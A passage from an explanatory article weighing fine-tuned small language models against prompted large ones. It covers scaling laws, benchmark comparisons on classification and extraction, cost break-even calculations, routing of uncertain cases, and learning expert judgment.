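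The complaints hold much more information than the labels, but it's mostly about what complaints look like. They matter here because a label means nothing without its complaint. At 200 tokens each, the 5,000 complaints total a million tokens. Fine-tuning processes them only a few times, while a prompt would have to include them all for every new query.

To get the same guidance into a few pages, somebody has to work out the rule behind the labels and write it down. That is easy if the shop has a clear policy, and tuning then loses much of its advantage. But people who sort complaints reliably may be unable to explain how they do it, as is common with expert judgment. Prompting is therefore limited by what people can state. It is also limited by how much the model can do with the prompt, which researchers can measure by putting the training examples themselves in it.

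### Giving the larger model the same examples

Most studies in which a small tuned model wins give it hundreds or thousands of examples and its rival only instructions. The larger model might have won with the same examples in its context. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, ran this control with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection chosen in 2022 because language models found it difficult, and held back 100 examples of each task for testing. For prompting, they tried several numbers of examples up to 100 and reported the best result. They also tested a combined method, in which the model trains on prompts that already contain worked examples and gets worked examples again when in use. The table gives average accuracy in percent. (A few of the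 tasks had fewer than 150 examples to train on.)

| Labeled examples available | Method | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 | Combined | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | Prompting | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| About 150 | Combined | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

With 30 examples, the prompted 27-billion-parameter model beat the tuned 9-billion one by almost 12 points, but with about 150, the tuned model won by 5.5. The prompted models gained nothing from the extra examples, even though the information was available to them. The 2-billion model never matched the prompted 27-billion one with ordinary fine-tuning, but it did with the combined method and 150 examples.

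Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger Google model of undisclosed size, scored 72.8% when prompted with 30 examples and 76.6% when prompted with the larger set. No model trained with ordinary fine-tuning beat it. With the larger set, both the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models beat it using the combined method.

On another 11 language tasks, most with 50 to 100 examples, the prompted 27-billion-parameter model scored 82.5%, the tuned 9-billion model 81.2%, and the tuned 2-billion model 77.7%. The combined method raised the 2-billion model to 84.3%. So a small model can beat a larger one from the same family on equal data, but in these tests it needed either more than a hundred examples or worked examples in its prompt in addition to tuning.

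The most lopsided result came from a parity task. The model sees a string of 20 zeros and ones and must write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit, depending on the running count of ones. The 27-billion-parameter model struggled to get 2% of strings entirely right, even with 300 examples in its prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% right with 100. Fine-tuning reached 100% after about 100 examples, and the combined method after about 30. The models failed to infer the rule from the examples, or to apply it, until training changed their weights. The rule fits in one sentence, so the difficulty here was not in stating it. This is better evidence for tuning over prompting than for small models over large ones. It also has limited practical importance, because a model that can run a short program can compute parity easily.

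The control is fair about data but doesn't show how well a prompt can do at its best. By default, the models received examples but no instructions. When Bornschein and colleagues reversed the answers to one task and added a sentence saying so, both tuning methods did much better, and a prompted model might well benefit too. On classification tasks, the models also chose the most probable label without reasoning first. Today's frontier models are much stronger than Gemma-2, and they routinely follow instructions and reason before answering.

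The models could already translate, and fine-tuning them on up to 1,000 sentence pairs of English and a less common language such as Kurdish made little difference to translation out of English. Translation into English was slightly worse than with prompting. The researchers suspect that the models were relying on what they had learned in pretraining and that so few examples could not add much.

### What repeated training adds

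Ghosh and colleagues tested models on invented languages, which remove two of these complications because they require no instructions and no prior knowledge. The models had to tell grammatical strings from almost grammatical ones, with a score of 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99, including one with half a billion parameters. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the most that fit in every model's context, the average score by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen.

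Those figures come from different numbers of examples. With equal numbers, tuning usually beat prompting, and its lead grew as the number of examples increased, though three models of about 7 billion parameters did nearly as well with prompting alone. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral learned from prompts better than the 12-billion-parameter one, so larger models within a family were not always better at this.

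Two further findings suggest why tuning helps. Repeating the examples in a prompt made results worse, whereas tuning used up to 50 passes over the same strings. A prompted model has to work out the pattern each time with a fixed amount of computation, while training can keep correcting the weights until the errors are gone. Prompting also did worst on a language the researchers built from tokens that the models had rarely seen in pretraining. Tuning did much better on it, so it could be useful to a company whose records are full of unusual codes.

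### When the prompt generalizes better

In these experiments the test items had the same form as the examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a model could draw conclusions from what it had learned (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either as training data or in the prompt, and asked it questions about what followed from them.

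One dataset describes fictional celebrities, for instance by naming a woman and saying she directed a certain film. The test gives the description and asks for the name. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, because it gave names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. Training had made certain words likely in a certain order, without giving the model a fact it could use in both directions. Similarly, a model that a shop trains on the sentence "refunds over £500 go to the Leeds office" might be unable to answer which refunds Leeds handles.

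Prompting also did better on syllogisms, such as concluding from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Its advantage was smaller on a dataset of facts about 110 related categories, in which one fact often supports another. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts. Drawing inferences about a new category was difficult with either method when the training data gave only its parent category.

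Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two. They put the dataset in a model's prompt, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set matched or beat prompting in many of the tests. The original facts already implied these conclusions, but the fine-tuned model used them much better when they were written out in its training data. The main experiments used one model and mostly nonsense words, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. Still, the study gives a good reason to put a policy manual in the prompt, where the model can reason from it, even if thousands of sorted complaints are better used as training data.

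### Trading model size against tuning data

Scaling laws for fine-tuning describe how well extra data can make up for a smaller model. An early example, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), measured the value of pretraining as the amount of extra Python code a model trained from scratch would have needed to match a pretrained one. When code was scarce, the benefit of pretraining grew with model size, meaning that larger models got more out of the same tuning data.

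Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization, and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of tuning data. $E$ is the error that remains however large the model and the dataset become, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task and method. If $N$ is cut in half, $D$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ to keep the loss the same.

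When training updated all the weights, $\alpha$ was 0.52 and $\beta$ 0.15 for translation between English and German, so halving the model required about 11 times as much data. The factor was about 5 for English and Chinese and about 7 for summarization. Going from 16 billion parameters to 1 billion takes four halvings, so by the formula it would require roughly 800 to 15,000 times as much data. Extra data helped less with LoRA, so even more was needed to make up for a smaller model.

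The formula compares tuned models only with other tuned models, so the small model's large disadvantage under it does not contradict the cases in which small models beat larger prompted ones. It does explain why the GPT-4.1 models moved ahead again on software tests once they too were tuned. Because the curve does not cover prompted models, a small model may need only enough data to surpass the large model's prompted performance.

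On some tasks, a few hundred training examples can be enough for a small model to beat a much larger prompted one. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) compared T5-L, a fine-tuned model with 800 million parameters, to GPT-3 prompted with up to 64 examples. With 512 training examples, T5-L scored 82.5% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, against 77.5% for GPT-3, and it was slightly ahead at finding answers in a text. On trivia questions with no text to consult, T5-L scored about 12%, against 71% for GPT-3, and increasing its training examples from 32 to 2,048 made no real difference.

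Extra data also appeared to make up for smaller model size more easily on tasks with a restricted set of answers. On those tasks, T5-L with four times the data roughly matched a model with four times the parameters. In the translation and summarization experiments, the formula would call for about 30 to 120 times the data to do the same.

Kirstain and colleagues checked that the task's format was responsible by removing the choices from multiple-choice questions. Without the choices, extra training examples stopped helping. Their explanation is that a model can learn from a few hundred examples how to eliminate wrong options or find an answer on a page, whereas each fact it has to recall must already be in its weights. Learning the capital of Micronesia, for example, does not help it answer a question about another country. This reasoning does not depend on GPT-3 being a base model, or on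 its being weak by today's standards.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tuned models on four customers' tasks at the AI company Baseten. Loss fell steadily as model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On two of the tasks, they also tripled the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000, which lowered the loss every time for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. How much the extra data helped depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model's size. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) reports that models of similar size can also respond differently to tuning because of their architecture.

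In the Baseten experiments, repeating examples was no substitute for adding new ones. After about two passes over the data, the quality of the models' work stopped improving and their ability to follow general instructions declined. In the reasoning experiment, by contrast, sixteen passes were best, perhaps because different things matter in customers' tasks and in long mathematical solutions. O'Neill and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models respond to fine-tuning like ordinary models whose size is roughly the geometric mean of their active and total parameters. One with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active at a time, performed like an ordinary model of about 8.5 billion.

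A published exponent is therefore a poor guide to a particular job. The shop would learn more by tuning its small model on a quarter, a half and all of its labeled complaints, and testing each version against the large model with its best prompt. More labels may close the remaining gap if accuracy is still climbing when the model is tuned on the full set, but they probably won't if it has leveled off below the large model's.

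## Classification and extraction: accuracy and cost

In classification, a model picks one label from a fixed list, such as the department that should handle a complaint. In extraction, it pulls specified facts out of a text, such as the order number and the disputed amount. Small tuned models have their best record on these two tasks. Developers have also tuned them to choose software tools and to imitate expert judgment, but labels and extracted fields are easier to check.

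T-Few, a 2022 fine-tuning method, used a few dozen examples per task to tune an 11-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-3 prompted with examples. In 2024, Predibase, a company that sells fine-tuning, tuned 310 small models for its LoRA Land project and reported that they beat GPT-4 by about 10 points on average.

### Four recent comparisons

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* is about relation extraction, in which a model identifies how two marked names in a sentence are related, for example that a person studied at a college. Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026), in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, describe a system at the online tutoring company Preply that identifies which of 34 grammar concepts a learner has used, marks the exact words and checks whether the usage is correct. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a classifier that checks whether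 content on Airbnb breaks the company's rules on pricing and payments. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, had models predict which of four mental-health forums on Reddit a post came from, and looked mainly at the anxiety forum.

The table gives F1 scores. Precision, $P$, is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, recall, $R$, is the share of the true cases that it finds, and

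$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The grammar scores and the one for GPT-6.1 Sol follow from the published precision and recall.

| Task | Tuned model | Training examples | Large models' prompt | Test items | Tuned model's F1 | Large models' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 0.5B | Up to 200,000 | List of labels, no examples | 53,123 from seven public datasets | 0.83 | GPT-5.4: 0.69; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.66 |
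| Grammar | 0.8B | About 187,000 | For GPT-5.4, 3,810 tokens of rules and examples | 689 learner utterances | 0.84 | GPT-5.4: 0.65; GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.75 |
| Airbnb's rules | 2B | Hundreds of thousands | About 400 words | 10,000 | 0.90 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.88 |
| Anxiety posts | 3B | 9,997 | Instructions, no examples | 9,167 (5,000 for the large models) | 0.81 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 0.81; Claude Sonnet 5: 0.85 |

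The small model clearly wins the first two comparisons and roughly ties the third. In the fourth, it ties with one large model and loses to the other.

### What the large models had to work with

In the relation-extraction study, GPT-5.4 received the list of allowed labels but no worked examples, and at its default setting it did no reasoning before it answered. The fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model had two worked examples in its prompt. When the researchers tuned and tested it without those examples, it scored 0.71, two points ahead of GPT-5.4. They trained each model only once and warn that differences of less than three points are only suggestive, so the two models are close to tied when neither has examples. The evidence is stronger for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which was tuned and tested without examples, scored 0.82, and beat both large models on all seven datasets.

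GPT-5.4 would probably have done better with examples. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026), even one example in the prompt improved results considerably, and using more than a few added little. The prompted models usually did slightly worse than conventionally trained classifiers. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without examples, to tuned models on four public benchmarks of sentiment and topic classification. The tuned models were competitive and often better. These studies suggest that examples would narrow the gap in relation extraction without closing it, though GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are well behind the best models of late 2026.

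The grammar study gave its large model, GPT-5.4, a much more thorough prompt. It described all 34 concepts, the difficult cases and the rules for marking words, with examples, and Preply had used it in a pilot version of the product. The tuned model needed a prompt of only 375 tokens. It also beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, by nearly nine points on ordinary learner speech and by eight on a second test of 2,977 utterances, almost all of which contained errors. Of the four comparisons, this is the best evidence that a small fine-tuned model can be more accurate than a large model with a thorough prompt.

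Some of the large models' errors were formatting errors. On 15% of the Reddit posts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave an answer that matched none of the four labels, and Huynh and Pham counted each one as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a valid label every time. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of its main comparison because fewer than 11% of its outputs were valid on the general datasets. A company using one of these models would restrict its output to the allowed labels, which would remove this disadvantage.

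The Reddit result also depends heavily on the choice of rival. Someone who tested only GPT-5.6 Luna would report that the 3-billion-parameter model had won by a hair, and someone who tested only Claude Sonnet 5 would report that it had lost by more than three points. (The tuned model also lost far more accuracy than Luna when the researchers deleted words such as "anxiety" from the posts.)

### Where the labels came from

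A fine-tuned model learns the habits of whoever labeled its training data. If the same people or program also labeled the test data, the model's score partly reflects those habits as well as its understanding of the text. A business that sorts complaints may want this, since it needs each complaint to go where its own staff would send it. But the larger model might have done as well if its prompt had described those habits.

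*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* compares a tuned 3-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.4 on literary and biographical text. On PG-Fiction, a set of passages from novels labeled by GPT-4o, the tuned model scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. On Biographical, which has human labels, they scored 0.92 and 0.83. PG-Fiction also has many more labels, 137 against 9, so the source of the labels isn't the only reason for its wider margin. Still, the nine-point lead on Biographical is the safer figure, and it barely changed when the researchers removed test sentences that also appeared in the training data.

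In CoNLL04, one of the seven general datasets, the types of the two names (a person and an organization, say) completely determine the relation, so a lookup table scores 100% without a language model. The tuned models' near-perfect scores on that dataset therefore don't measure how well they read.

For the grammar tests, two people labeled every utterance independently and a third settled their disagreements. The training labels came from GPT-5.4. The small model could still beat GPT-5.4 on the tests because Preply gave GPT-5.4 a lot of help with the labeling. It sent GPT-5.4 the pilot's earlier answers, one utterance at a time, with hints from grammar software and a list of differences between the learner's sentence and a corrected version. A program then rejected answers that broke the rules. GPT-5.4 also wrote 90,000 artificial examples to cover rare concepts and mistakes.

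Without that work, the small model did worse than GPT-5.4. When Celikik and colleagues trained it on GPT-5.4's unreviewed answers, its F1 was 0.50, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5.4. The small model cheaply reproduced the results of an expensive process. The published comparison does not include GPT-5.4 with the same hints and checks, so it is unclear whether the small model outperforms that process or only imitates it well.

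Part of the model's lead also comes from the rules for marking words. The scores in the table count an answer as right only if the concept, the exact words and the judgment of correctness all match. If only the concept has to match, the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol falls from nearly nine points to about four. Celikik and colleagues also tested the model on 200 artificial utterances that GPT-5.5 had labeled under different rules about where a marked phrase begins and ends. The F1 for exact phrases fell from 88% to 63%, although the phrases overlapped with the right ones about as often as before. These boundaries matter to Preply because it highlights the phrases for learners, but they have little to do with knowledge of grammar.

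The large model can also benefit from sharing a source with the judge. GPT-5.5 judged the systems' explanations of learners' mistakes and accepted 99% of GPT-5.4's and 94% of the small model's. After human reviewers checked the judgments, the acceptance rate was about 95% for both.

None of the four studies comes from a company that sells the tuned model or a tuning service, so in that respect they are more credible than LoRA Land. But the Preply and Airbnb engineers were describing systems they had built themselves. Companies seldom write about small models that failed, so the published successes are a poor guide to how often such projects succeed.

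### Equal accuracy, faster and cheaper

Airbnb's fine-tuned classifier performed about as well as the large models. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of Gemma4-E2B, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion effective parameters, from 0.563 to 0.902. Gibson and Elmalaha then tried a 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and common false alarms, which raised the commercial models' scores by one to three points, to about the level of the tuned model.

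The scoring also slightly favored the tuned model. The tuned model outputs a probability, and the engineers reported its F1 at the cutoff that gave the best result on the test data. Most of the commercial models output only true or false, so they had no cutoff to adjust.

Matching the larger models' accuracy was enough for Airbnb, because its check runs before content appears on the site and has to finish within 200 milliseconds. The tuned model typically took 35 milliseconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900. At thousands of requests per minute, it also cost about 1% as much to run. Valdes Gonzalez likewise found tuned models to be 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster than prompted ones. Advantages of this size don't depend on a few points of F1, so they are likely to remain after the next improvement in large models, unless prices fall as well.

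### How small a model will do

In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could fill in ten fields from a line on a card statement, such as "SQ* WAL-MART #1234", for Mastercard. The fields include the merchant's name, the street and the payment intermediary. Experts labeled 6,125 lines for training. The table shows results on 1,213 test lines. The last column counts a line as correct only if all ten fields are correct.

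| Tuned model | F1 (%) | Lines fully right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 87.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 94.8 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 96.6 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 96.8 | 91.5 |

Most of the benefit of increasing model size is reached by 0.8 billion parameters. Below that size, F1 understates the losses, because one wrong field may make a whole line useless. The scores are slightly too high because the researchers chose the best version of each model using its test set results.

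The study compared the tuned models only with untuned versions of the same models, so it does not show that small models beat frontier models at this task. The best untuned model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, reached 75.8% with a prompt that spelled out the rules. Some of the others failed largely because of formatting errors. The untuned Llama, for example, often copied the whole input into an extra eleventh field.

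When the list of labels is fixed, a generative language model of any size may be unnecessary. An encoder, an older type of network, reads a text and gives a probability for each label without generating text. RoBERTa, an encoder with 125 million parameters, averaged 0.83 on the same seven relation datasets, matching the best 0.5-billion-parameter model. On the Reddit posts, a 110-million-parameter encoder also scored 0.83 and beat the tuned 3-billion-parameter model, though the encoder had three times as many training examples. An encoder can only choose among the labels it was trained on, so the shop would have to retrain it each time a department was added.

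Very small generative models can also fail abruptly. When Preply used the same training recipe on an earlier Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the company's software could not read 57% of the model's outputs, compared with 0.03% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model.

### When tuning pays for itself

Tuning costs money up front and then saves a little on each call. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of labeling, engineering and training, $p$ the cost of a call to the prompted model and $c$ the cost of a call to the tuned one. The number of calls needed to recover the fixed cost is

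$$N^* = \frac{F}{p-c}$$

Suppose the shop spends $25,000 on labeling and engineering, and each call costs $0.0040 with the large model and $0.0002 with the small one. The shop saves $0.0038 per call by using the small model, so it breaks even after about 6.6 million calls. That takes a little over two months at 100,000 complaints a day and almost two years at 10,000 a day.

The shop will also have to retrain the model as its products and departments change. If it handles $v$ calls a month and spends an average of $R$ a month on retraining, the time to break even, in months, is

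$$T^* = \frac{F}{v(p-c) - R}$$

Retraining at $5,000 twice a year averages $833 a month. At 100,000 complaints a day, this hardly matters. At 10,000 a day, it uses up most of the $1,140 the shop saves each month, and the break-even point moves from under two years to nearly seven. Below about 7,300 complaints a day, the savings don't cover the retraining.

A fall in the large model's price has a similar effect. If the price halves just after the shop has paid for tuning, the saving drops to $0.0018 a call and the break-even point rises to about 14 million calls. If the price keeps halving every year, a shop with 10,000 complaints a day will never recover its $25,000, because all its future calls to the large model would have cost only about $21,000.

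Prompt caching also favors the large model, because providers often charge less for the opening part of a prompt when it is the same in every call. If $0.0030 of the $0.0040 pays for fixed instructions, and the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for them, a call costs $0.0013 and breaking even takes about 23 million calls. At Airbnb's volume, frontier models still cost about a hundred times as much to run as the small one, even when Gibson and Elmalaha assumed a 71% cache hit rate, which was higher than they saw in practice.

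The small model's cost per call also depends on volume, because a rented graphics processor costs the same when idle. On Airbnb's task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were cheaper than a dedicated graphics processor below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, or about 22,000 to 43,000 a day. A shop with 10,000 complaints a day is well below that, but it may not need a graphics processor. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* estimates that a 0.5-billion-parameter model takes about 0.18 seconds per short text on an ordinary desktop processor, so 10,000 would take half an hour.

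Published savings often cover only running costs. Preply's small model costs about a sixteenth as much to run as GPT-5.4, but that figure excludes training, the calls that still go to GPT-5.4 when the small model fails, and the use of GPT-5.4 to review 100,000 records and write 90,000 more.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) sorted written survey answers at Walmart into 16 topics with a RoBERTa-based encoder. They estimated the cost of labeling its data at $11,000, while GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt cost $16 per 10,000 answers. If RoBERTa's running costs are ignored, the labeling pays for itself after about 6.9 million answers. Putting 20 answers in one prompt cut GPT-3.5's price to about $4 per 10,000, which raises the break-even point to 27.5 million answers, a number few surveys reach. Accuracy was a better reason to tune, since RoBERTa's F1 was 96% and GPT-3.5's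 was 83% at best.

### Sending the hard cases to the large model

The Walmart team got its best result by using both models. RoBERTa classified every answer, and GPT-3.5 reclassified those where RoBERTa's confidence in its top label was below 0.5. This is called routing, or a cascade. F1 rose from 96% to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of sending every answer to GPT-3.5.

It may seem odd that a model with an F1 of 83% could improve one with 96%. If a share $q$ of the cases goes to the large model, the overall accuracy changes by

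$$\Delta = q\,(b - a)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the small and large models' accuracy on those cases alone. Suppose that 4.4% of the cost means about 4.4% of the answers, and treat F1 as if it were accuracy. Then a gain of 1.5 points requires GPT-3.5 to be about 34 points more accurate than RoBERTa on the answers it received. That is plausible, because RoBERTa was unsure about exactly those answers. GPT-3.5 is a very old model by the standards of 2026, and a current one would probably correct more of them.

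*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of grading in education, names two conditions for passing a small model's uncertain cases to a large model to work. The small model must be less accurate on those cases than on the ones it keeps, and the large model must be more accurate on them than the small one. Both conditions held for the study's three pairs of models, but the benefits varied. With two Claude models, the system sent 7% of cases to the large model and came close to its accuracy. With two Gemini models, it cut costs by 81% but was clearly less accurate than the large model, because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

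Labeled data can be used to correct a model's confidence scores. In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) did this for a photo-management company's search queries, from which a model had to extract details such as the camera and lens. Kotte prompted two models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. He used 22,500 labeled queries to estimate how often the small model was wrong at each level of confidence, and sent queries to the large model when the estimated chance of error was too high. The average gap between estimated and actual error rates fell from 12 percentage points to 3. The combined system reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.847 for the small model and 0.932 for the large one, at a reported saving of 31% over using the large model alone.

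That saving is probably too generous. Kotte's formula charges a query that goes to the large model only for the large model's time, although the small model has to answer first to produce a confidence score. The reported costs imply that about 53% of queries went to the large model. If each of those also pays for the small model's attempt, the saving falls to about 13%. In general, routing costs

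$$c + q\,p$$

per query, which is less than $p$ only if $q$ is below $1 - c/p$. In Kotte's system the large model cost three times as much as the small one, so routing stops saving money once two thirds of the queries are passed on. With the shop's prices, where the large model costs 20 times as much, the limit is 95%. Routing therefore suits a tiny specialist backed by a frontier model better than two models of similar size.

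The second model can also be fine-tuned. *AutoRelAnnotator*, by Rokon, Desai and colleagues, describes another Walmart system, built to assess the relevance of search results, in which uncertain cases go through a series of progressively larger fine-tuned classifiers.

Routing fails when the small model is confidently wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the small models' output uncertainty was close to zero for both right and wrong answers, so no cutoff could separate them. Preply's system sends work to GPT-5.4 when the small model's output fails a validity check or the service breaks down, but this does not catch well-formed wrong answers. The shop could estimate how many such errors it has by asking staff to check a random sample of the complaints that only the small model handled.

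## Expert judgments that are hard to put into words

The shop can easily write down which department handles a double charge, but it may find it harder to write down which complaints deserve a personal apology, even if an experienced manager decides this reliably. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) calls this tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain from experience and can't fully explain. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Fine-tuning can still draw on such knowledge because the model learns from people's decisions.

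### Bridgewater's document filter

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to filter what its investors read. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a post from June 2026, describes six tasks. Three are about relevance, such as whether a news article matters to a senior investor or whether a central bank document indicates where interest rates are going. The other three are about finding boilerplate in documents and emails. Bridgewater's investors found the tasks trivial but had trouble explaining their decisions. For example, they rejected an article about Trump's claim to Greenland and accepted one about his threat of tariffs on China, though both mixed geopolitics with finance.

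Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the tasks. For example, they split "relevant" into "interesting" and "uninteresting" because some news, such as a small company's stock-market listing, is relevant to finance but too minor for Bridgewater. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, with the best model at 78.2%. Automatic prompt optimization did not raise it further. The tuned model reached 84.7%, made 30% fewer errors than the best frontier model, and cost 13.8 times less to run.

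Better prompts therefore accounted for most of the improvement from 50% to 84.7%, and tuning supplied the rest. The investors could put much more of their standard into words than the first prompts contained. The gain from tuning still mattered to them, because they wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in daily work.

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investors. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and the team found that many of the labels were wrong. Paying investors to relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels and ran it on the same documents. Investors reviewed only the documents where the model's answer differed from the vendor's label. A model can usually reproduce labels it has trained on, so a mismatch suggests either a hard case or a wrong label. This method is better at catching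 scattered mistakes than consistent ones. If the vendors' staff had marked every small listing as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have reviewed those documents.

Beating the best frontier model took changes to the training method as well as good labels. The untuned model scored 44.8%, and a standard form of reinforcement learning raised it to 73.5%, still below the best frontier model. The final recipe changed how training mixed the tasks, replaced the loss function and added distillation from the model's best earlier version. Removing any one of these changes cut accuracy to below 75%. Between the standard method and the final recipe, F1 on the three relevance tasks rose by only 4 points, to 93%, while average accuracy on all six tasks rose by 11 points. Much of this later improvement probably came from finding boilerplate, which requires the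 least taste.

The tuned model, Qwen3-235B, was also large. It has more parameters than GPT-3, though it uses only 22 billion of them at a time. It should respond to tuning like an ordinary model with about 72 billion parameters, according to the geometric-mean rule that O'Neill and colleagues found. The study therefore supports tuning over prompting but provides little evidence about small models.

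Both firms also gain from the result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the training service the team used, and The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from the companies' own evaluation. The companies do not give the number of training or test documents, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 6.5-point lead might be chance. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's version of the post, attributes the result to the fund's private labels rather than public financial text, but neither version reports results for a model trained on public text.

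### Learning research taste from journals

A Tsinghua University study, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), found a much wider margin with a much smaller model. The researchers trained models to judge research ideas, using journals as the source of labels. For management research, they sorted 19 journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited," and labeled each article with its journal's tier. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the journal, authors and results. The training set had 4,479 pitches. The test set had 120, with 30 from each tier, so guessing would score 25%.

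Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2% after about an hour of training on one graphics processor, while eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches on which one tier got the most votes. In seven other social sciences, the best fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% and 85.5%.

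The frontier models had to guess where the journals set the boundaries between tiers, because their prompt defined the tiers by novelty and usefulness and gave no examples. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest one. A model could do badly on this test even if it was good at telling which of two ideas is better. Gong and colleagues also tested that ability by showing a model two pitches and asking it to pick the one from the higher tier.

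| Model | Right tier out of four (%) | Better of two pitches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.0 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4.1, tuned | 55.0 | 84.3 |

The tuned model's lead over GPT-5.2 falls from 24 points to under 6. Untuned GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on pairs, so tuning improved its ability to judge relative quality by about 8 points. Much of the gap on the main test seems to come from the tuned model having learned where each tier begins and ends, which a few examples per tier might have conveyed. Gong and colleagues left examples out because an article's journal also depends on how well its authors did and wrote up the study, which makes any single label noisy, but the 4,479 training labels contain the same noise.

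### Leakage, surface cues and model size

A model might score well because the articles were in its training data or because it relies on cues unrelated to quality. To guard against the first problem, Gong and colleagues tested only on articles published after June 2025 and kept them out of the tuning data. They cannot rule out that some commercial models were trained on these articles, but this would mostly have helped the frontier models.

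Surface cues are harder to exclude. The researchers argue that if such cues revealed the tier, untuned models would have done better than chance. This argument is weak, because a cue helps only a model that has learned which tier it indicates. Many of the journals cover one specialty, so a pitch's topic may give away its tier. In psychology, where the best tuned model scored 85.5%, the second tier includes the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* and the lowest includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. Nothing would lead an untuned model to put a pitch about religion in the bottom tier, but a tuned one could learn to from the training examples. The results for economics fit this explanation. The best model's F1 was about 85% for each of the two lower tiers, which include journals of health, agricultural and cultural economics. It was 54% for the top tier, which consists of five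 general journals.

In another check, the researchers cut the management pitches to between 40 and 60 words, which removed much of the theory and the language about contributions. The tuned GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the score of GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model had evidently learned more than phrasing, although a shortened pitch still reveals its topic.

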